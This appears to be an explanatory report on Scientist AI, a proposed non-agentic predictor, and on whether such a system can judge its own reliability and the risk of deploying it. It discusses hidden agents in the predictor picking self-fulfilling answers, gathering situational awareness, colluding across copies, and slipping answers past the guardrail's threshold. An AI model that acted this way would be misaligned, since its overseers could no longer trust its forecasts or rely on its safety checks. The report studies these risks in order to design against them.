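# Asking a non-agentic world model to assess its own reliability and safety

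## What is being asked, and of what kind of system

A non-agentic world model is an AI system that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true, without pursuing goals. A doctor could ask one whether a drug will work, and an engineer could ask whether a spacecraft will reach orbit. Users can also ask self-questions, which are about the system itself, its answers or its deployment, such as "Is this answer trustworthy?" and "Would deploying this system raise the risk of catastrophe?"

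People have good reason to ask a world model about its own reliability and safety. It is most useful where nobody can check the result beforehand, for instance before a drug trial has run or before an AI agent has carried out its plan, and a good record on easier questions is only a partial guide to its performance in those cases. It may also draw on more information about the likely effects of its own release than any reviewer could read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training such a system to learn how much to trust its own outputs, so that it would avoid overconfidence and could serve as a safety check on other AI. However, if the system is unreliable, its estimate of its own reliability may be unreliable too.

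The leading design is Scientist AI, a research programme of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

### The Predictor

The core of the design is the Predictor, a trained system that takes a question in the form of a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The input must be either true or false, so "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualifies but "Hello!" does not. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities, but for which words come next in a text rather than for whether the text is true.

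What should the number be? On the Bayesian approach two things settle it: a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, and the data. Take a new drug that may cause liver failure (the figures are invented). One in ten compounds of its chemical family has turned out to be toxic to the liver, so the prior is 10%. A toxic drug would cause liver failure in one patient in 150, a harmless one in none. A trial of 200 patients then finds no case. A harmless drug produces that result every time and a toxic one about 26% of the time, so the probability that the drug is toxic falls to

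(0.10 × 0.26) / (0.10 × 0.26 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.028,

or roughly 3%. A clean trial of only 20 patients would have left it at about 9%, close to where it started.

Scientist AI applies this rule on a far larger scale. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replace the two hypotheses with an enormous family of causal models. Each is in effect a computer program that works out every variable from its causes and some random noise, and the prior favours shorter programs. Conditioning that prior, P_0, on a fixed dataset of n records, D_n, gives the ideal posterior:

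P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question and x is whatever context the user supplies.

The records need some preparation because most text consists of people saying things. LawZero's pipeline would store direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. It would store nearly everything else as a communication act, which is a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. For example, if a manufacturer called its drug safe, the pipeline would store the fact that the manufacturer said so. Whether the drug is safe would be a hidden variable whose probability the system has to infer from all the evidence together.

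No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the Predictor, written Q, is a neural network that approximates the ideal posterior. The gap between its answer and P_n is the approximation error. A helper, the Explainer, can narrow this gap by proposing intermediate statements (for example, that a breakdown product of the drug damages liver cells), which the Predictor evaluates and averages over. The Predictor is also stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier queries and its output depends only on the current one.

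Separate code, the Scaffold, controls what the system outputs. It can release the Predictor's number, withhold it, or first run a guardrail, which blocks any output whose estimated contribution to harm reaches a threshold. The guardrail gets these estimates from the Predictor itself, so questioning the Predictor about its own outputs is a routine part of this design.

### "Non-agentic" and "honest"

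*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on three things: the range of actions open to a system, its tendency to favour some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. The overview proposes restricting the actions and removing the preferences while letting the intelligence grow. A non-agentic Predictor can still forecast what agents will do, much as a criminologist can forecast burglaries. "Non-agentic" describes only the Predictor. A Scaffold that connects it to other tools, or to an agentic model, may produce a system that is agentic as a whole.

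Consequence-invariant training is the main method for keeping preferences out of a Predictor. It never rewards or selects the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. To illustrate the danger, LawZero gives the example of a footballer asked to predict a match he is playing in, who can guarantee he is right by predicting a loss and then losing on purpose. A Predictor scored in training on the results of its own released answers would have a similar opportunity to make its predictions come true. LawZero's training would score it only against a fixed dataset. Later events could be included as ordinary records in a future dataset for a new training run.

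Bengio and colleagues call outputs honest if they are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. An answer is non-strategic if the prior, the models and the data determine it and no preference about its effects plays a part. The 2026 paper states that such an answer can be wrong. The prior may be bad, the data thin or the computation too short. If no hypothesis the system considers is true (misspecification), even the ideal posterior can be badly off. That posterior need not be calibrated against the world, which makes calibration a somewhat awkward part of the definition. It seems best to take "honest" as meaning faithful to the ideal posterior, and to treat calibration as a further property that one hopes will follow.

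### Four things a self-question may mean

The Predictor can't evaluate the statement "This answer is trustworthy" until someone says what would make it true. The user or the Scaffold must also write the answer into the query, because the Predictor has no memory of it. Suppose the Predictor has assigned a probability of 3% to the statement that the drug causes liver failure, and somebody asks whether to trust that estimate.

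The user may only want to know whether the drug causes liver failure. On this truth reading, the self-question repeats the original question, so a consistent Predictor will return 3% again and the user will learn nothing new.

A more useful request is to ask whether 3% is close to the ideal posterior, which this report calls the approximation reading. As Bengio and colleagues observe, a claim such as "the ideal posterior for liver failure is below 5%" is either true or false, because the prior and the dataset determine the answer even if nobody has time to compute it, just as the digits determine the result of a long multiplication. The Predictor can give that claim a probability, and any uncertainty in the result reflects limited computing rather than uncertainty about livers. A bound on the approximation error would also serve. If the error is at most one percentage point, an answer of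 3% places the ideal posterior between 2% and 4%, which is under 5%. If the error could be three points, the ideal posterior could be as high as 6%, so the claim might be false. The 2026 paper leaves the actual size of the error to future work.

On the fit reading, the question is whether the ideal posterior itself matches the world. Suppose the drug is harmless to most people but destroys the liver in carriers of a rare gene variant, and the trial enrolled no carriers. The calculation above allowed for only two possibilities, that the drug harms one patient in 150, whatever their genes, or that it harms nobody. Both are false, so the 3% is a poor guide even though the arithmetic is correct. A single drug could not reveal this, since some drugs given 3% will be toxic even if the posterior fits. Testing the fit would require collecting many statements given 3% and checking whether about three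 in a hundred proved true. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of their causal models is correct, which rules out misspecification, and they concede that whether the ideal posterior adequately recognises the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

On the consequence reading, the user wants to know what releasing the answer, or deploying the whole system, would cause. This is the natural way to read the question about catastrophe. Answering it requires an intervention, written do(...), which means setting a variable from outside and asking what follows, rather than learning the variable's value. The difference can be large. Learning that a well-informed Predictor arrived at 3% gives someone some reason to think the drug safe. If someone instead sets the released figure to 3% by hand, they learn nothing about the drug, and the figure matters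 only through its effect on the doctors and patients who read it.

The consequence reading also needs a baseline and a harm event, H, which is the outcome the designers have specified as the one to avoid. For one answer, Bengio and colleagues compare releasing it with withholding it. For deployment as a whole, they compare the guarded system with one that withholds every answer. They measure the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which gives due weight to changes in small risks. A rise from 3% to 6% adds about 0.72 on this scale, while a rise from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk adds 0.69, although the risk rises by only 0.0001 percentage points.

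Each row of the table below describes a case in which the Predictor answered 3%.

| Case | Does the drug cause liver failure? | Is 3% close to the ideal posterior? | Does the ideal posterior fit the world? | Does releasing the answer cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is one of the few toxic ones that a sound trial misses by bad luck; clinics go on testing patients' livers and catch the damage early | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
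| The drug is harmless, but the network failed to connect two records that would have justified 20% | No | No | Yes | No |
| The drug harms carriers of a gene variant that no hypothesis covers; doctors prescribe it to them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The drug is harmless and the figure is sound, but clinics drop liver tests that had been detecting hepatitis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reassuring answer under one reading therefore does not carry over to the others. For example, more computing power should bring the Predictor nearer to the ideal posterior, which helps in the case of the two unconnected records. In the case of the gene variant, it only brings the Predictor nearer to a misleading number, and in the case of the abandoned liver tests, the number was already fine. A user who asks "is this trustworthy?" and gets a high probability should find out which of the four statements the system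 was evaluating.

### The programme and the dispute

Nobody outside LawZero can yet put any of these questions to a Scientist AI Predictor. *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026) reports that the organisation began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be, but its immediate aim was a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. That same month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

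Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. But in late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no prototype of Scientist AI, only concept papers and one experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The 2026 safety paper sets out what the step of sorting facts from claims must achieve, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm for that step and leaves empirical validation to later work.

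For now, the dispute over self-questions rests on theory and on experiments with other kinds of model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested self-exclusion, which means leaving the system, or the influence of its answers, out of the world it reasons about. The 2026 paper takes the rival view that the system should predict the effects of its own answers like any other events, since a forecast that ignores them can be wrong or dangerous. Sceptics reject self-certification, which means trusting a system because of its own favourable assessment, since a fault that corrupts its answers may also corrupt the assessment. Others think self-assessment is useful if someone else can check it.

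## The view that the system should be left out of the world it models

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it describes. If a respected AI system predicts that a candidate will win an election, donors may switch to that candidate and help them win. In their 2025 plan for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues proposed to avoid such effects by having the system predict what would happen in a hypothetical world where it doesn't exist, or where it exists but affects nothing else.

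### Reasons for leaving it out

The best argument for leaving the system out of the world it models comes from warnings. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing this winter if nobody repairs it and a 1% chance if engineers do, and the engineers will only act on a reported risk above 10% (the figures are invented). If the system tries to account for its own influence, no answer is right. A report of 30% leads to repairs, which lower the risk to 1%, while a report of 1% leaves the dam unrepaired and the risk at 30%. But the question "How likely is the dam to fail if nobody sees this forecast?" has a single answer, 30%, which is the figure the engineers need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a 2021 paper on how to design safer AI, argues more generally that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

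In other cases, more than one prediction would turn out to be correct. A bank may survive if the system predicts survival and collapse if it predicts collapse, because depositors read the prediction. As Bengio and colleagues observe, even a system that aimed only at accuracy would then in effect choose the outcome. Asking the system what would happen if nobody read its prediction removes that choice.

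This matters more if the system has goals its designers did not notice. Bengio and colleagues do not expect their training to produce a hidden agent inside the Predictor, but they want to limit what one could do. If each query has exactly one correct probability, a hidden agent can influence events only by giving wrong answers, which training penalises. If several answers are equally correct, the agent could choose the one whose effects it prefers, and training would not penalise the choice.

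They also want to deny a hidden agent situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Agents usually keep this knowledge in a lasting internal state. The Predictor has no such state between queries, but a hidden agent might rebuild one from clues in the query, such as a remark that the health ministry will read the answer tomorrow. A query that never mentions the system gives a hidden agent fewer such clues.

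### How to leave it out

The 2025 plan describes three ways to keep the AI out of the world it models. The simplest is to write the query without mentioning the AI. Where that is impossible, the user can add a premise that the AI has no connection to its surroundings, or that someone deletes its output immediately. The third is for designing experiments, where a system looking for informative results might come up with a plan to tamper with the instruments or its own code. The designers can treat the AI's computation as outside the hypothetical world, so that it doesn't consider such plans.

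The deletion premise descends from the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains why that alone doesn't make it safe: if its designers score it on accuracy, it has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would do anything for reward, and looked for a way to make it harmless. In their design, an erasure event, E, occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time the oracle earns nothing and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

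R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Since only erased answers earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting what F would be if nobody read the answer. And since nobody does read an erased answer, the answer can't affect F:

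mean(F | E, o) = mean(F | E) for every o.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. When the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6, with a forecast of 6, earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts but not when they were public, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. The only public forecast for this company that would have come true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That is 75% more than the company would have earned without a public forecast, so someone who wanted to know how strong the company was might prefer the forecast of 6.

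A practical drawback of this design is that the oracle will give a useful answer to "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody really does test the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposed a variant in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model the system uses to work out its answer. Scientist AI also does without real erasures and rewards, and writes the erasure into the query instead. This takes less work, but the Predictor loses the examples that real erasures supply of what happens when nobody reads the answer, and has to infer this from other evidence.

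In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (July 2019), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, suggested a world model with no concept of "me", so that it would not know it exists. Such a model might learn from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project, but even if it was running on that computer, it would never conclude that the project was itself. To look for a cancer cure, a program would search the model for the most likely scenario in which somebody finds one.

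Byrnes saw that this would become awkward once the oracle was famous. If someone asked about Alzheimer's disease, the model might return a scenario in which scientists in Mexico consult their oracle, and the model would then have to predict the oracle's answer. The prediction would be imperfect, because a perfect one would require the model to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on forever. Byrnes therefore advised asking for a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

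One reader replied that such a system would probably be safe, but that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a trained model would lack a concept of itself. Byrnes soon dropped the requirement. In August 2019, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* called it unnecessary and possibly harmful, because it seems useful for a system to know how it formed its beliefs. Byrnes still held that questions should ask what people would do if the world contained no AI with broad, human-like abilities. The 2025 plan likewise relies mostly on what the user puts into the query.

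### What happens to the two self-questions

A user may want to know whether to trust the Predictor's answer that the drug has a 3% probability of causing liver failure. If the system is left out of the world it models, the user can't refer to "this answer", but can still ask most of what they want to know. They can ask again whether the drug causes liver failure. They can check the 3% against the ideal posterior by asking, without mentioning any AI, whether a certain prior conditioned on a certain dataset gives a probability below 5%. They can also ask how often drugs that passed similar trials later proved toxic, which is evidence about whether the posterior fits the world.

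The deletion premise causes no problem here either, because a drug's toxicity doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. Placing the computation outside the world is less suitable, because "this answer" then refers to something the hypothetical world doesn't contain. That world also lacks the network's training and any fault in the network.

Leaving the system out creates a much bigger problem for the question "Would deploying this system raise the risk of catastrophe?" The only part of the question that remains is how likely a catastrophe is. If the computation lies outside the world, nobody in that world can deploy it. It is then unclear what would make "deploying this system would raise the risk" true or false, so the Predictor can't evaluate it.

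The deletion premise does allow an answer, but a worthless one. Call the premise E again, and let H be the harm event. Nobody reads a deleted answer, so setting it to one value or another makes no difference to H:

P(H | E, do(o)) = P(H | E) for every o.

If the system is left out of the world it models, releasing an answer and withholding it carry the same probability of harm, so the answer's estimated effect is zero. This is true of a weather forecast and of an answer confirming that a chemical weapon design would work. Suppose releasing the 3% figure leads clinics to drop their liver tests, which raises the probability of some serious harm from 1% to 2%. The true effect is a rise of about 0.70 in log-odds, but the estimate is still zero because, under the premise, the clinics never see the figure and keep testing. That zero follows from the user's own assumption, so it is not evidence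 that the system is safe to deploy.

The premise can still supply half of the comparison, the risk if people withhold the answers, but even this half needs care. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to get safe and useful predictions from AI, warns that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a scenario in which they do suggests that something unusual has happened. Given that somebody deleted its output, the Predictor may infer an accident or an emergency ban, which would change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Treating answers as interventions, as Bengio and colleagues do in the 2026 safety paper, avoids this inference.

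Other predictors cause a further difficulty. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed that if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle will be forecasting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a similar problem, in which other systems predict what the deleted answer would have been and people read those predictions, and gives a "generally pessimistic" assessment of conditioning on people ignoring the output. A premise that removed every such system would avoid this difficulty, but it would describe a world even further from the real one.

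### Premises that the data rule out

A premise can also be so far from the real world that no answer is correct. The probability of y given x is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(y and x) / P(x).

If the data rule out x, P(x) and P(y and x) are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. Any number q then satisfies q × P(x) = P(y and x), so training can't favour one answer over another. Bengio and colleagues recognise that this gives a hidden agent the freedom they wanted to remove. In the 2026 paper's terms, the answer is unique whenever the prior gives the premise and the dataset a joint probability above zero.

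A premise about a future answer should pass this test, because the dataset ends before anyone releases or deletes the answer. The premise "This AI does not exist" is riskier, because a later dataset might store logs from the running system as facts, which would give the premise a probability of zero.

If the dataset has only press reports, the premise could still be true, because the pipeline stores the reports only as claims. But the reports would then have to be false, and the hypotheses that explain this may be ones in which journalists and researchers are less reliable than they seem. That could lower the Predictor's confidence in a published drug trial and move its answer away from 3%, even though the AI has nothing to do with the drug.

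Very improbable premises cause problems even when the answer is well defined. Suppose x has a probability of one in a billion, and x and y together have a probability of three in a hundred billion, so the probability of y given x is 3%. If the system overestimates the joint probability by one in ten billion, its answer becomes 13%. The guardrail in the 2025 plan would reject impossible premises, and could also reject those whose probability falls below a small threshold. As the AI becomes better documented, the premise "this AI does not exist" becomes more likely to be rejected.

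### Describing the system from outside

Users could avoid false premises by describing the system in the third person. Byrnes suggested this for the self-unaware oracle, comparing it to "holding up a giant mirror". Users could describe a neural network's design, training and guardrail, and ask how the probability of H would change if hospitals adopted the network. They could also state that such a network had assigned a 3% probability to a claim about a drug, and ask how likely that figure was to be within two percentage points of the ideal posterior.

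This is a much weaker form of self-exclusion. The hospitals in such a query still read the system's answers, so the Predictor can account for clinics that drop their liver tests. The query leaves out only the fact that the system it describes is the one answering. This is a clear gain for the question about catastrophe, but the assessment can be no better than the description and whatever the dataset adds to it, and the description will omit any fault the designers don't know about.

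The Predictor might recognise itself in a description of the system. A commenter on the forum post announcing Bengio and colleagues' plan thought that a powerful system was "pretty likely to hypothesise about itself". A description of the exact dataset and training method may fit only one system, and a Predictor that knows a good deal about AI research could probably work out which. The user could make the description vaguer, but it would then contain less information about the system.

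One reply is that recognition does no harm without memory or goals. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes conceded that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He now thought the important question was whether any step in a system's processing happened because of its expected effects on the outside world. A learner that must guess its own internal activity from a moment ago, along with the rest of its data, might get some simple patterns right and keep being surprised by others, without ever trying to make its activity easier to guess. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly hold that a system can have any depth of understanding without having a preference about how the world turns out. Since the Predictor is stateless, whatever it recognises during one query is gone by the next.

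A lack of memory does not rule out collusion between copies of a network. The copies share the same weights, so they could all follow a strategy that training had built into those weights, without exchanging a message. The forum commenter also objected that counterfactual queries fail if systems collude. That would be a problem for the plan's second instance, which checks whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm.

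The argument therefore depends mostly on the system having no goals. A commenter on the 2021 post argued that training could produce a system that plans to affect the world even if nothing rewarded it for doing so, because such a system might be the simplest one that did the task. Byrnes answered that a system unable to make real-world plans should be simpler still and just as good at prediction. The commenter doubted this, since the ability to plan may come with abilities that prediction needs anyway.

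Bengio and colleagues also appeal to simplicity in their 2025 plan. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a hypothesis 1,024 times less probable under the prior. But this penalty applies to the hypotheses, not to the network that approximates the posterior. For the network, they argue that computing power is scarce, so working out a complicated takeover plan would use up capacity it needs for its predictions. That seems plausible for elaborate plans, but less so for a slight bias in a few answers.

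The reply is also somewhat circular. Self-exclusion was partly a safeguard in case training failed to keep goals out of the system. If recognition is harmless only when training has succeeded, third-person descriptions don't provide that safeguard. Success in training also removes much of the reason for hiding the system from itself, leaving the argument from the dam and the bank, where the answer's influence causes trouble even if the system has no goals.

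### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Critics of self-exclusion argue that a system that can't model itself can't predict a world it belongs to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops this argument for agents that have to predict one another. Each agent acts on its beliefs about what the others will do, so to predict the others accurately, an agent must model itself as part of their environment. Agents in this framework therefore predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, and are uncertain about both.

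*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related criticism of AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a reinforcement learning agent. It calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because AIXI treats itself as acting on the world from outside, with a policy that nothing in the world can overwrite. The obvious fix is to have one model predict both actions and observations together. According to the paper, researchers usually assume that this fix fails, but nobody appears to have analysed it in detail.

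Both papers are about agents. The Predictor doesn't choose actions, but part of the argument still applies to it. If a drug company expects regulators to consult the Predictor, it may design its trials to get a favorable probability from it. To forecast those trials, the Predictor has to model what the company believes about the Predictor. A forecast for a world without the Predictor would describe trials the company has no reason to run, and the error would grow as more regulators relied on the system.

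The criticism is most damaging to the self-unaware oracle of 2019, which would permanently lack the relevant knowledge. In the 2025 plan, each premise applies to a single query, so the same Predictor could assume in one query that nobody reads its answer and drop the assumption in the next. The effect of the assumption then depends on the subject. It takes nothing away from a forecast of a drug's toxicity, and it makes the forecast about the dam useful. For a company's profits, it makes the difference between 6 and 7.8. If the user asks what deploying the system would do, the assumption removes everything they wanted to know.

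## The view that the system should predict the effects of its own answers

Suppose a government will release a new AI system only if the system estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 2%. Suppose also that the risk would be 4% if the system were released and 1% if it were held back. If the system leaves itself out of the world it models, it reports 1%, which is correct for a world without it. The government then releases the system, and the risk rises to 4%.

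In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed instead that the Predictor treat its own answers as events in the world and forecast their effects like any others. Fornasiere and colleagues had described the difficulty with this in March of that year. A predictor that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, but one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling answers. The 2026 safety paper tries to avoid both problems by arguing that a system can predict an effect even if its training never rewarded it for causing one.

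### How released answers enter the model

The Predictor's estimate for a statement y in context x is Q(y | x). The Scaffold then releases an answer, Q̃(y | x), which is either a probability or a marker meaning "no prediction". The two can differ because the Scaffold may withhold the estimate or release a different number. The user sees only the released answer.

Bengio and colleagues build the Predictor's language in layers so that it can reason about released answers. The bottom layer holds ordinary statements, such as "this drug causes liver failure". The second layer adds statements about the system's released answers to questions about the bottom layer. The third adds statements about the answers to questions about the second, and so on without end. Each added statement gives one binary digit of a released answer, and a further digit records whether the Scaffold released anything. With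 ten digits, for example, the closest a released answer can get to 3% is 31/1024.

The layers block self-referential paradoxes such as "The system will give this statement a probability below 50%". If the system answers 10%, the statement is true and 10% was a poor answer, but if it answers 90%, the statement is false. In the layered language, a statement that refers to a released answer is always in a higher layer than the question that was answered, so it can't be part of that question. Somebody could still write the paradox in plain English, and the pipeline that prepares the statements would presumably have to reject it.

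But a forecast can affect an event even when the question doesn't mention a forecast. "The dam will fail this winter" is an ordinary bottom-layer statement, yet a warning may lead engineers to repair the dam. This kind of loop comes from the forecast's effects in the world, not from the question's wording, so the Predictor needs a causal model to handle it.

### What an answer can change

The Predictor considers only causal models in which its released answers cannot affect the dataset that trained it. This condition holds for any real system whose dataset is complete before it releases its first answer. The rule lets Bengio and colleagues divide all the variables into past and future. The past contains the dataset, the causal laws and anything that could have caused a record in the dataset, and the future contains everything else, including the released answers.

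The past here includes whatever helped produce existing results, so the division is not quite by date. A drug's toxicity counts as past because it affected the results of the drug's trial, even if doctors only discover it years later. Whether clinics will keep testing patients' livers next year is a question about the future.

On this view, releasing an answer counts as an intervention, written do(Q̃(y | x) = q). Adding this intervention to a query may change the Predictor's estimates for future variables, such as the number of clinics that test for liver damage, but must not change its estimates for past ones, such as the drug's toxicity. Without this rule, a Predictor that received its own 3% estimate as part of a query could treat it as new evidence that the drug was safe and lower the estimate, although nobody had learned anything new about the drug.

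The question can differ from the one that the released answer addresses. For example, a user could ask how many clinics would drop their liver tests if the system released a figure of 3% for the drug. Self-exclusion made this kind of question impossible to answer.

The Predictor would have to predict the effects of its answers without any examples of people reacting to them in its dataset, because it has not released any answers yet. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that was already at work in the past. On this assumption, the mechanism that governs how engineers respond to warnings today will also govern how they respond to the Predictor's warnings. Bengio and colleagues also suggest running small experiments in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

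The assumption is reasonable for physics, but less so for people's reactions to a predictor far more accurate than any they have consulted before, since they may defer to it or panic in ways that past forecasts never caused. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such "if you were to output q" questions accurately as an open problem. The formal language as defined also does not contain do(...). The 2026 paper sketches a repair and leaves the details for later.

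### When no single number is right

The government's decision shows why the intervention matters. If the announced figure is below 2%, the government releases the system and the risk is 4%, so the figure was too low. If the figure is 2% or more, the government holds the system back and the risk is 1%, so the figure was too high. Even with complete information about the government and itself, the system would have no correct figure to announce.

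The trouble is that "How likely is a catastrophe?" leaves the government's decision open, and the announcement then settles it. Two other questions fix the decision first, and both have answers:

P(catastrophe | do(release)) = 4%

P(catastrophe | do(hold back)) = 1%.

The difference is about 1.42 in log-odds. The government can compare the 4% with its 2% limit and hold the system back, which is surely what the rule is for.

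The same applies to the dam, which has a 30% chance of failing if the system gives no prediction and a 1% chance if it releases the 30% figure. Self-exclusion was designed to supply the first figure. Bengio and colleagues can therefore keep the most useful question from the 2025 plan and add the one it left out. They also avoid a far-fetched premise, since the Scaffold can withhold an answer at any time.

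Sometimes people want a single forecast anyway. For such cases, the 2026 paper has a consistency condition. A released number q meets it if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

which means that the Predictor's estimate is still q after it has allowed for the effect of releasing q. A price forecast is consistent, for example, if traders who read it move the price to the level it gave.

No announced figure can be correct under the government's rule, because the risk drops abruptly from 4% to 1% when the figure reaches 2%. A correct figure would exist if the government's response were gradual. Suppose it is certain to release the system after an announcement of 1%, certain to hold it back after 3%, and steadily less likely to release it as the figure rises between the two. An announcement of 2.2% then gives a 40% chance of release, and the overall risk is 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.2%. This forecast is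 correct but not much use to the government, because it mixes the danger of the system with a guess about what the government will do. Separate figures of 4% with release and 1% without it would be more useful.

### Who chooses between consistent answers

In other cases, several answers are consistent. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the announced risk of collapse is 20% or less, which makes the true risk 5%. If the announced risk is higher, they withdraw their money and the true risk is 90%. Both 5% and 90% are consistent answers, so whoever chooses between them largely decides whether the bank survives.

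Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to make this choice using explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria may include calibration on the fixed dataset, results on a fixed set of tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If the harm event includes the bank's collapse, the Scaffold could release 5% because that answer is safer.

A few months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had instead suggested that the system could choose without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the answer that "commits the least about the future". If that means the answer closest to even odds, the system would answer 90% and probably cause the bank to fail. The later proposal avoids this result, but the system as a whole now influences events on purpose. Its designers accept that, provided the influence comes from code that people can inspect and not from a preference hidden in the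 Predictor.

If no answer is consistent, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between the announced number and the Predictor's estimate once people have reacted to it. For the government with the sharp cut-off, this is 2%. After that announcement, the government holds the system back and the risk is 1%, so the gap is one percentage point. The gap would be about two points if the announced number were just below 2%.

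However, the paper does not specify how to measure the gap. Suppose the risk after release were 3.9% instead of 4%. Then 2% is still the closest answer in percentage points, but 1.99% is closer in log-odds, with a gap of 0.69 compared with 0.70. If the Scaffold announces 1.99%, the government releases the system. The choice of units, which an auditor could easily overlook, would then determine whether the system was released. In a case like this, it seems much safer to report the two conditional risks or to give no prediction.

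### The guardrail's two estimates

Even a consistent answer may be dangerous to release, so the guardrail checks its likely effects. The Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely the harm event H is if it releases the number q, and how likely H is if it gives no prediction. It then calculates the rise in log-odds:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = no prediction)),

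where logit means the log-odds and c is the context, which may include earlier queries. If releasing the answer would lower the risk, Δ counts as zero. The Scaffold releases the answer if Δ is below a threshold α and withholds it otherwise.

Suppose that the probability of harm is 0.0010 if the Scaffold withholds the answer and 0.0015 if it releases it. Then

Δ = ln(0.0015/0.9985) − ln(0.0010/0.9990) ≈ 0.41.

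The Scaffold releases the answer if the threshold is 0.5 but withholds it if the threshold is 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lets an answer raise the odds of harm by up to about 65%, and a threshold of 0.3 by up to about 35%.

Because the rule is based on proportional changes, it can allow large absolute changes when the risk is already high. The same rise of 0.41 would take a risk of 30% to about 39%, and a threshold of 0.5 would allow that too.

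In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing the figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. The example doesn't give the risk of harm without the answer, although the rule depends on it. If that risk is 1%, the rise in log-odds is about 3.7, and any sensible threshold would block the answer. But if the user is already so close to making the toxin that the risk is 25%, the rise is only 0.25, and even a threshold of 0.3 would allow the answer. A separate limit on absolute risk would catch this case, but it would also block harmless answers whenever the world was dangerous for other reasons.

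The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. For instance, if a hospital takes "no prediction" to mean there is nothing to worry about, withholding may be as dangerous as releasing a falsely reassuring figure. The guardrail would then find that releasing the figure adds no risk, and would release it.

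The Predictor supplies both the answer and the two estimates of the risk. Some of its errors will cancel out. If it underestimates both risks by half, at 0.0005 and 0.00075, the rise is still about 0.41. But if it underestimates only the risk of release, at 0.0012 instead of 0.0015, the rise falls to 0.18 and the answer passes either threshold. An error of three in ten thousand is enough to change the outcome, and the dataset may contain little direct evidence about this risk. Bengio and colleagues advise setting the threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. They also suggest, as future work, a separate estimator of that error, which would be used to adjust the threshold.

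### Why predicting an effect differs from seeking it

A Predictor that can work out the effects of its answers may come to choose answers for those effects. The developers call their Predictor "disinterested", which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains as having no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They rely on consequence-invariant training to make it disinterested.

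This requirement covers the objective that scores the Predictor, the procedure that updates it, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers have, or the effects anyone expects or hopes they will have.

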